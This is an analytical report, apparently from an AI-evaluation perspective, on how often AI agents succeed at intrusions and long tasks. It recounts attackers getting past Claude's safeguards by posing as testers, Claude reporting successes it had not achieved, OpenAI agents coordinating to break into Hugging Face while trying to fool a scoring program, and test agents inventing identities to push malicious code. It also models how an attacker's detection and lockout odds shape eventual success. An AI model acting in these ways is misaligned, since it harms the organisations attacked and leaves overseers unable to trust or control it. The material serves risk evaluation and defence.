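AISI says that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any security team that was watching. Outpacing the team depends on running time, which the success rates for Zero Energy don't measure. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast. Suppose an alarm goes off as soon as the attack starts, and the security team needs 24 hours to shut the intruder out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would finish with more than eight hours to spare, while GPT-6 Astra's would be little more than half done when the team shut it out. A team that needed only four hours would stop both models, since even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

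A defended test should therefore record when the first alarm goes off, how long the defenders take to act on it, and how much of the attack the agent has left at that point. Total running time isn't enough, because an agent that runs for 15 hours but sets off its first alarm in the last ten minutes leaves the defenders almost no time to respond.

The agent should also have a reason to avoid detection. In The Last Ones, it can make any amount of noise without consequence, and its success rate may depend on that. If AISI told an agent that detection would end the attempt, it might work more slowly, use more tokens and succeed less often, or it might do just as well without the noise. AISI would also have to time human experts again under the same rules.

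Testing repeated attempts would need a different design too. Each of AISI's ten attempts on The Last Ones starts fresh, so the agent never faces defenses that were changed after an earlier intrusion. Real defenders change passwords and repair the weakness an intruder used. To find out how much a second attempt helps an attacker, evaluators would have to leave the defenders' changes in place and have the agent attack again.

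AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. For the next version of Zero Energy, it plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to start agents both outside and inside the network. Agents that start outside would first have to get into the network, a stage that both ranges have so far skipped.

Irregular already tests evasion, along with network attacks and the search for flaws, in a set of 22 smaller challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once. Counting a single success as a solve makes sense when an attacker can retry in private, but it is least informative for evasion, because an agent caught on its first attempt may not be able to try again.

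## Rates of success in real intrusions by AI agents

AI agents have also attacked people and computers outside simulations. In 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 organisations. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Later that month, agents in one of AISI's tests tried to deceive strangers on the open internet.

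Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long human hackers would have needed for any of these attacks, so their task length is unknown. The evidence is better on how many agents or targets the attacks involved, how long they lasted, how often they succeeded and what happened when they failed.

### An espionage campaign with about 30 targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the hackers got past Claude's safety features by pretending to be a security firm testing defences.

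Intrusions carried out with Claude succeeded against "a subset" of about 30 targets according to The Hacker News (2025), and against a small number according to Anthropic. If that number was three to five, the success rate was 10 to 17 percent per target. The rate per attempt was probably lower, because an agent can try many ways into the same company. At the busiest point, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

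Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. If those percentages refer to working time, the hackers could attack five to ten times as many organisations as they could have by hand. Claude still fell short of dangerous autonomy, because people chose the targets and made the important decisions.

Claude also reported successes it hadn't had. It sometimes claimed that login details worked when they didn't, or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. If it really got into four organisations and wrongly claimed another four, the success rate based on its reports would be 27 percent instead of 13.

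Failing to get into one organisation apparently did the group little harm, since it could carry on with the others. But every intrusion depended on accounts with Anthropic, so when Anthropic banned those accounts, it stopped all 30 operations, at least until the group found another model. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't have this weakness.

### Seven hundred agents against one company

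From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

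Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the specified flaw gave them no way to reach the data. They looked for ways to trick the scoring program instead, and most of those that joined the attack did so to find information about that program on Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. That is only about 25 per participating agent. The true number of actions may be higher, since Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions tens of thousands.

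The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If the whole attack on Hugging Face counts as one attempt, then the only attempt succeeded. But very few of the 700 agents made the discoveries it depended on. One agent found working login details on 10 July and, early the next morning, a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal files. That afternoon, another agent became the first to run its own code on them. The other agents could build on these results without repeating them.

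Agents that share discoveries can be far more likely to succeed than the same number working separately. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries and each agent has a one in 200 chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one in eight million chance of making all three, so the chance that at least one of 700 separate agents succeeds is about one in 11,000. If the agents share each discovery as soon as one of them makes it, the group has a 97 percent chance of making each discovery and a 91 percent chance of making all three.

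These invented figures assume that the agents' chances of success are independent, which is too generous for agents that are mostly copies of one model and tend to get stuck in the same places. The real effect is hard to measure. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but they are unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

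A failed experiment usually harmed only the agent that tried it. Agents with little of their budget left often ran experiments that risked crashing their own computer and ending their run. One such agent ended its run by trying to force a reset. When it never reported back, other agents posted warnings not to repeat the test.

Alarms didn't stop the agents either. On 27 June, during an earlier ExploitGym run, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the agents, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed some of the weaknesses they had used, and it resumed its hacking tests three days later. OpenAI noticed more suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it the next day to the Hugging Face attack, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

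OpenAI says the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. They did break in, but they did not achieve the purpose of the break-in, since Wijk and colleagues found no general method of fooling the scoring program by 13 July. The agents had not needed one. They had worked out how to generate the data that proved success, but held back because they expected a check on how they had obtained it, which OpenAI wasn't running. The attack failed to achieve the agents' own goal, but Hugging Face still had intruders in its production systems. A success rate that measures whether an agent reaches its goal can therefore miss harm done along the way.

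### Attempt rate and success rate

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) provides the clearest figures on how often agents try something harmful without being told to. It covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, from tests in late July. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet, which occurred in ten of the runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs, although some actions had limited effects.

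The attempt rate is the share of runs in which an agent tries a harmful action at all, here 10 in 122, or 8.2 percent. The success rate is the share of those attempts that achieve the harm. Together with the number of runs, they give the number of successes to expect:

expected harmful successes = runs × attempt rate × success rate

At an attempt rate of 8.2 percent, about 82 of 1,000 runs under the same conditions would include an attempt. Even if maintainers and other defenders stopped 95 percent of these, about four would succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be between 98 and 99 percent.

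The attempt rate varied greatly between models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The figure of 82 in 1,000 therefore applies only to AISI's mix of models. A thousand runs of Mythos 5 alone would include about 209 with an attempt. The other five models made no attempts, but this is weak evidence that they rarely make attempts, because they had only about nine runs each. A model that makes an attempt in a quarter of its runs would make none in nine runs about 8 percent of the time.

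The 122 runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. As with the message board at OpenAI, one agent's behaviour made similar behaviour by others more likely. The true uncertainty in the overall attempt rate is therefore wider than the 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent calculated by treating the runs as independent.

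The success rate is even less certain than the attempt rate. Even if all ten runs with an attempt failed to do serious harm, that would be weak evidence about later runs, because a true success rate of 26 percent would still produce that result about 5 percent of the time. At that success rate, 1,000 runs, including those without an attempt, would lead to about 21 harmful successes. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant.

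The success rate in the formula is the rate among runs where an agent decides to attack. A rate from a test like The Last Ones, where the evaluators tell every agent to attack, should not be used in its place, because the runs where an agent decides to attack may involve unusually capable models or unusually hard targets. An agent that starts attacking while looking for a shortcut may also do worse than one that sets out to attack from the start.

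### What raises the attempt rate

When a person orders an attack, the attempt rate is how often the model complies. Claude probably complied most of the time once GTG-1002 had deceived it. The rate depends much more on circumstances when nobody orders the attack.

In the Hugging Face attack, the same models could look nearly harmless or nearly certain to join, depending on whether they had found the message board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5 percent of them joined. But among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined.

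Task difficulty also had a large effect. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. AISI found that mistakes in its instructions had led some agents to conclude that their task had no permitted solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

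OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the board when they could work for longer. An agent that would give up after an hour may try something forbidden if it has three days. Running time therefore adds to the danger even when it doesn't make an agent more capable, and a time horizon doesn't measure this effect.

### From tests to ordinary use

The attempt rate of 8.2 percent applies to AISI's test conditions, not to ordinary use of agents. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It set them difficult hacking tasks and hadn't told them to leave the public internet alone or to avoid deceiving people. It isn't yet sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and not characters in a test. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

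OpenAI estimated from preliminary experiments on ExploitGym that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when run with the software and instructions that accompany its public products. If AISI's rate fell by a factor of 100, about 0.082 percent of runs would include an attempt. This is only an illustration, because the two organisations tested different behaviour in different models.

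Ordinary use also involves far more runs than a test. At an attempt rate of 0.08 percent, a million runs would include about 820 attempts, and a 5 percent success rate would turn those into about 41 harmful successes. A hundredfold rise in the number of runs cancels out even a hundredfold fall in the attempt rate. The attempt rate in ordinary use should be lower than 0.08 percent, since most people don't give agents impossible hacking tasks.

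Intrusion attempts also occur outside hacking tasks. In a training run in May 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. To get online, the agent tried to break into one of the few services it could reach. The attempt failed, but blocked links are a common problem in office work.

Deliberate attackers are another exception, because they have no reason to keep the protections that lower the attempt rate. If they use an open-weight model without safeguards, their conditions may be closer to AISI's permissive ones than to those of a consumer product.

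### How much reassurance the limited damage gives

None of these episodes came close to a catastrophe. The espionage group got into a few organisations, Hugging Face kept operating, and AISI's agents did no known harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said it was exploring what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

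Carreira's description makes the small amount of damage weaker evidence that the agents were incapable of causing more. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that obtained a credential that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running servers. It chose not to because of the ethical risks, though it kept using stolen credentials. The attempt rate in the formula was therefore close to zero for destructive actions, so the attack gives almost no information about how often they would have succeeded. A person who wanted to cause damage could have given agents with the same access a different goal.

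The objection still holds for the largest harms. Breaking into an AI company's servers is far from causing mass deaths, which would require attacking targets whose failure kills people or is very hard to reverse. Such targets may be better isolated than Hugging Face was, and their operators may respond faster. None of the three episodes tested whether an agent could get through such defences, or keep an attack going for weeks while skilled people tried to stop it.

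One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Calling it a major warning shot seems justified, mainly because of the attack's scale. Before July 2026, people could reasonably doubt that hundreds of agents could divide up an attack without a person organising them. The agents did so within days, using a message board they had improvised.

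The attack also moved faster than Hugging Face's response, since the company cut the agents off more than a day after they first ran code on its systems.

Estimates of success rates from incidents like these also include only the attacks somebody noticed. Hugging Face discovered its intruders, Anthropic spotted the accounts, and AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving its network. The published success rates would be too high if failed attacks went unrecorded, and too low if successful ones went undetected. Undetected successes matter more for judging danger, since those intruders may still have access.

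## Work in which a failure is costly or goes unnoticed

An intruder who fails to break into a server usually knows at once, but failures in much other work are harder to notice. A payroll run with the wrong tax rate looks correct until somebody complains, and an agent that gets it wrong half the time may be worse than no agent. Criticism of the 50 percent horizon is strongest for this kind of work, which some harmful plans also include.

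### How reliable an agent has to be

Some forecasters feared that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart by outgrowing its tasks. Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary success rate of 50 percent, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80 or 95 percent. On the chart, the model reached tasks of about 16 hours at 50 percent success, but only four hours at 80 percent, the latter figure according to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Marcus added that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent, and he expected the model to complete under 20 percent of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work.

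Kwa's remark that some tasks need 98 percent or more can be turned into a rough rule. Suppose a success saves an employer V dollars and an unnoticed failure costs L dollars. Ignoring the price of running the agent, she breaks even when pV = (1 − p)L, which gives

p = L / (V + L)

If a failure costs as much as a success saves, an agent breaks even at a 50 percent success rate. It needs 98 percent if a failure costs 49 times as much, for example when each correct payroll run saves $100 and each bad one costs $4,900 to fix. On the curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, a 98 percent success rate corresponds to tasks that take a person about 22 seconds. That end of the curve is poorly supported, but the true figure is probably far below the model's 50 percent horizon of nearly five hours.

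She can also reach 98 percent by checking the work and rejecting what fails. If the check misses a share m of the failures, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

If an agent succeeds 50 percent of the time and a check misses one in ten of its failures, 9 percent of the accepted work is wrong. With an agent that succeeds only 5 percent of the time, about two thirds of the work accepted by the same check is wrong. To reduce the error rate to 2 percent, the check could miss at most one failure in 50 for the first agent and about one in 900 for the second. Rerunning an agent until its work passes the check doesn't change these error rates.

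An agent that rarely succeeds is useful only where its work can be checked almost perfectly, as proofs in Lean can. An intruder can test each password an agent collects but has no such test for its summary of stolen documents. The hacking group GTG-1002 had this problem when Claude presented public information as secret.

### Whether people do any better

One reply to Marcus is that people fail at long tasks too. METR's baseliners completed nearly all of the four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks. If an agent must complete half of all month-long tasks to count as equal to a person, it might have to do better than people do.

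A post on the forum LessWrong, now titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, proposes comparing agents with the baseliners rather than a fixed success rate. It defines an agent's horizon as the task length at which METR's curves for the agent and for people cross. GPT-5 was less reliable than the baseliners only on tasks longer than four and a half hours, about twice its 50 percent horizon. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months by METR's measure over the same period.

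The title comes from what happened when the post's author added Claude Opus 4.5. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation, with the subscript h for humans, the curves cross where

log₂(t) = (α − αₕ) / (β − βₕ)

Opus 4.5's success rate falls with task length about as slowly as the human baseliners' does, so the two trend lines are nearly parallel and cross at a task length of about 845,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as the baseliners on METR's longest tasks, the lines would cross at 35.9 minutes. The author warns against taking the 845,000-year figure literally and asks for better human baselines.

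The human baselines are probably weak. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that many baseliners failed because they lacked the expertise, were interrupted or got bored. METR's payment scheme also encouraged them to guess quickly and give up early. These problems don't apply to an AI model, and because of them the human failure rate probably overstates how hard the tasks are for a committed professional.

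The reply shows that a 50 percent success rate on very long tasks is a poor test of whether an agent matches people. By the post's extrapolation, the baseliners would complete only about 3 percent of month-long tasks. But this doesn't make an agent's failures less harmful, since a payroll error does the same harm whoever makes it. A person who gives up also knows that she hasn't finished and can tell her employer, whereas an employer whose agent hands in wrong work as complete has to discover the error.

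### OpenAI's own research tasks

The most detailed figures on success in real jobs come from OpenAI. In its November 2026 report, it estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports the company's caution that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If staff now delegate harder tasks, the agents have improved more than the table suggests, but if staff have learned which tasks suit an agent, some of the gain comes from their better choice of tasks.

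The kind of work makes as much difference as the length:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference code is the software that runs a finished model for its users. In broader categories, TechRadar gives 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. Task length may explain some of these differences, if monitoring tasks tend to be short.

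A higher success rate doesn't always make an agent safer to rely on. Tests can reject faulty inference code before anyone uses it, so an agent that fails three times in four may waste little more than the time spent on the failed attempts. An agent that monitors training runs with a 79 percent success rate fails at about one task in five, and a fault it overlooks could waste days of expensive computing before a person notices.

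Many of the failures at OpenAI appear to do little harm. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, the company's September figures show that a person had to step in on more than half of four-to-eight-hour jobs. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result and does the whole task herself if the agent has failed. At a 46 percent success rate, she saves about 53 minutes per task on average. With a six-hour task and a 35 percent success rate, she saves 96 minutes, so the longer task is better to delegate even though the agent fails at it more often.

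Those savings depend on finding the mistakes within half an hour. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain errors that take a person a lot of effort to correct.

### Testing Naam's 80 percent horizon

Naam's 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes, which he adjusted upward for flawed requests and faulty tools, is also based on OpenAI's data. He says this horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters expected.

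A rough test is to fit METR's curve to the two success rates OpenAI gives for each month. The fit needs a single length for each group of tasks, and the geometric midpoint is a reasonable choice. That is 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer.

| Horizon from the fitted curve | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

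The October figure agrees with Naam's, though partly by luck, since his includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. The slow growth of the 80 percent horizon also fits his argument. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80 percent horizon doubles with every five points on the index, so the horizon should have grown almost fourfold in those seven months.

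At 50 percent success, by contrast, the length of the tasks the agents could complete rose 2.6 times in seven months. That is a doubling about every five months, close to the recent trend on METR's tasks. If the fit is right, OpenAI's agents became much better at hard tasks they complete some of the time, but the range of tasks they complete reliably barely grew. That would disappoint an employer but be useful to somebody who can discard failed attempts.

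However, the 80 percent figures are sensitive to small errors because they lie outside the range of the data. Raising October's success rate for the shorter tasks by two percentage points and lowering its rate for the longer tasks by two would move the 80 percent horizon to 34 minutes, while the opposite changes would move it to 3.5 minutes. The same errors would leave the 50 percent horizon between 1.6 and 2.6 hours. Naam's estimate should be steadier because he had success rates for more task lengths and months.

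Impossible tasks also matter more at 80 percent. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible as written, removing them would raise the fitted 80 percent horizon from 16 minutes to 26. If a fifth were impossible, removing them would raise it to 44 minutes. If OpenAI left that fifth in, no agent could score above 80 percent.

Naam says the adjustment changes none of his main conclusions, and he is probably right about the level of ability. Even a horizon of 44 minutes would be 12 times shorter than the one he projects from the general index. But experts may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed, which could explain most of that gap. OpenAI's data therefore show that a published horizon can't be applied to a real workplace, but they are weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

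### Work that needs judgement

According to METR's paper, as quoted by Witkin, automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments" in its tasks. But designing new AI tests requires such judgments, and in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful.

People had to establish that, which limits what repeated attempts could add. If one design in 20 were useful, METR would need about 45 designs for a 90 percent chance of at least one useful one. Reading them at an hour each would take a researcher more than a week, and she might have designed a good test herself in that time. Lee points out that in real workplaces people may not even agree on whether a task was done well.

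Short tasks can need judgement as well. Epoch AI's researcher went through his emails, each of which would take him only minutes to deal with, and asked why an AI couldn't have handled them. To answer a message about a possible job, an AI would have to know whether he wanted the job and when he was free. To follow up on a project, it would have to know what he had said in an earlier conversation. His examples are from 2025 and he didn't run a model on them, so they explain the difficulty but don't measure it. An agent with access to his calendar and notes would now get further. But if it guessed wrong, it might send a polite, fluent reply before anyone noticed the mistake.

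The results of some tasks can't be checked until much later. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. This work can look impressive on the first day, but it will take a year to find out whether the model succeeded, so repeating the task until it works isn't practical.

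According to the same commentary, the gaps in the model's ability are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. These are impressions, not measurements. If they are right, using a second AI to check the first would catch fewer failures than its owner expects, and even a small rise in missed failures matters a lot when the success rate is low.

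AI agents show some signs of greater consistency where answers can be marked right or wrong. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. An analyst would need to know which questions those were before she could depend on its answers to them. The model's success rate on a single attempt must lie between 62.5 and 92.5 percent, depending on how often it answered the other questions correctly.

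### Mistakes that an agent had the evidence to catch

An agent could make up for a low success rate by noticing and correcting its own mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such corrections in 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. For each run, they traced the earliest mistake that led to the failure and looked for anything that should have exposed it.

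In 72 percent of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. Somebody or something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error. The mistake typically occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the typical gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. In a six-hour run, the error would occur after about an hour, and about four hours of work would be built on it before the failure became visible.

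Some failures came from outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the AI provider's content filter shut down the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written, but that would have looked like a normal result to a user.

These figures need some caution because an AI model, Claude, did the annotation, and most of the runs were attempts at question-answering benchmarks by systems that are no longer current. Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their data can't show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed. The content-filter result is the most reliable because it came from a simple text search.

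### When attempts are slow and physical

A failed attempt is easier to repeat on a computer than in a laboratory. In a randomised trial of AI models from mid-2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI help. Four of the 77 people with help succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The trial found no sign that the models helped, but nine successes are too few to rule out a benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so AI help could have nearly doubled the success rate. The trial also measured what people achieved with a model's advice, which isn't the success rate of an agent working alone.

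Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. These models are much better at computer work and may also give better advice, but it is unknown how much that would help a novice do lab work. The 2025 result shouldn't be read as a limit on current models.

The time an attempt takes has changed less. The agent in the hypothetical break-in would need under 19 hours to make the 45 or so attempts required at a 5 percent success rate. If a laboratory attempt took a month, one person would need nearly four years to make as many. Forty-five people could do it in a month, but they would have to buy 45 sets of supplies and all keep quiet, and any one of them could end the effort.

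### A simple model of terminal failure

The chance that a failure ends everything can be built into the calculation for repeated attempts. The model below is a simple illustration and not a published result. Each attempt has one of three outcomes: it succeeds with probability p, it ends the whole effort with probability c, or it fails harmlessly and allows another try. The probability of a harmless failure is 1 − p − c, so the chance of succeeding eventually is

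p + (1 − p − c)p + (1 − p − c)²p + … = p / (p + c)

| Success per attempt (p) | Terminal failure per attempt (c) | Eventual success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 33% | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 9% | 1.8 |

The odds that an agent eventually succeeds are p to c, where p is its chance of succeeding on each attempt and c is its chance of being caught and shut out. A defender who doubles c cancels out a doubling of p. If failed attempts never shut the agent out, one with a 5 percent success rate would have a 95 percent chance of getting in over the 57 attempts that fit into a day. A 10 percent chance of being shut out on each attempt cuts that to 33 percent, and more attempts can't raise it.

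The model assumes that p and c stay the same from one attempt to the next, that the intruder never runs out of time or money, and that she recognises a success at once. It also assumes that a terminal failure ends her attempts for good, although an intruder who can move on to another company has lost only one target.

Constant p is the least realistic assumption, because failures cluster. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of its targets, never succeeds on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest, and one failed attempt in five triggers a lockout. For the last third, p is 0.5 and c is 0.1, as in the table's first row. Across all the targets, the agent eventually succeeds 61 percent of the time, instead of the 83 percent that a constant p of 0.5 would give. Without lockouts it would still reach only 67 percent, so in this example lockouts lower the success rate much less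 than the targets the agent can't manage.

Holding c constant may overstate the intruder's chances. A security team that has seen two failed log-ins will probably look harder at the third, which makes later attempts less useful to the intruder than the first.

Running time also affects c. Suppose the agent tries the locked server at random moments on different days, and an inspection always catches a break-in that is under way. If each attempt takes 25 minutes and inspections happen every four hours, the agent is caught on about 10 percent of attempts and eventually succeeds 81 percent of the time. Hourly inspections reduce its eventual success rate to 41 percent. An equally skilled agent that worked twice as fast would succeed 66 percent of the time under hourly inspections.

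### Counting the actions that matter

Most of an agent's actions carry no risk of a terminal failure, because they change nothing outside the agent's own workspace. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding Turner in the company's chat system. It sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

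The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, about one every 13 seconds. Only two of them, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside. The agent copied no code and never restored the account's name. The run was fairly long by number of actions or by minutes, but nearly all of it was harmless waiting, and only those two actions could have caused trouble in a real company.

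A high number of actions can even be a sign of failure. Wang and colleagues note that repeated errors can lead an agent to use 80 operations on a task that needs 20. The 17,613 actions recorded in the attack on Hugging Face are also a poor guide to its severity. A single command from the agent that was able to delete running servers could have done more damage than the thousands of actions before it.

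Separating the two kinds of action also changes the estimate of c. If each outside change has a 5 percent chance of ending the effort, a run with two of them has about a 10 percent chance of a terminal failure. Applying that 5 percent to all 98 actions would overstate the run's chance of terminal failure as 99 percent. The separation also helps a supervisor, who could reasonably review two actions in 22 minutes but not 98.

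Undoing such actions is harder than undoing an agent's own mistakes. Restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. It wouldn't have given the renamed account its old name back, and a restored agent can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments.

Counting only the outside changes an agent makes would miss much of the harm in espionage, because copying a secret leaves the original unchanged. The count also has to include anything the agent sends out.

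## The limits that evaluators have set for dangerous autonomy

A supervisor can review an agent's risky actions as they happen, but evaluators have to judge a model before most of its runs have taken place. They and the AI companies therefore choose warning lines in advance, and a model that reaches one needs closer study or stronger protection. The lines measure quite different things:

| Line | Level | What it measures |
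|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier checkpoint | Software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours | Task length |
| METR's limit of November 2025 | A 50 percent horizon of 20 hours | Task length at a set success rate |
| METR's concern about AI research | Researchers work over ten times as fast as without AI | Speed of people's work |
| Anthropic's present line | AI brings two years of progress in one | Outcome (the company's pace) |
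| OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | Attacks on well-protected systems without human help | Outcome |

None of them includes the agent's own running time.

### METR's 20-hour limit

METR relied on the time horizon most directly in 2025, in its reports on GPT-5 and on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It put the 50 percent horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To estimate how far OpenAI's models could improve in the next six months, METR calculated plausible horizons and growth rates from many random samples of its data and extended each trend forward. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier. For each future date, METR took the value that 97.5 percent of the projections stayed below.

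METR's worst-case projection was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most other ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours, and it judged even a 20-hour horizon too short for the catastrophes it was considering. METR didn't say at what horizon the danger would begin, so a model above 20 hours isn't necessarily dangerous.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon would have had to grow about 7.4-fold to reach 20 hours, which would have taken almost a year if horizons doubled every four months. Starting from the top of METR's interval, it would have taken about seven months.

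METR checked whether its scoring had made the model look too weak. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. When METR also counted successful cheating as a success, the horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, still far below 20 hours.

METR also calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as whichever real agent did best on it. That horizon was about 10 hours, or more than 15 without the faulty tasks. METR warned that the figure is biased upward because it selects lucky runs, and that no agent could come close to it with one attempt per task. But an intruder can also select lucky runs if she tries several models and can tell when one has succeeded, so for her the margin below 20 hours may have been closer to a factor of two than a factor of seven.

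GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80 percent horizon was about 30 minutes. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the model's 50 and 80 percent horizons, gives it a 16 percent chance of success on a 20-hour task. METR gave the model and an early version of it two tasks that METR thought would take a person more than 20 hours, and they failed all ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 16 percent chance of success, all ten would fail about 17 percent of the time, so the failures are only weak evidence that the models can't occasionally complete such tasks.

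### From the horizon to a catastrophe

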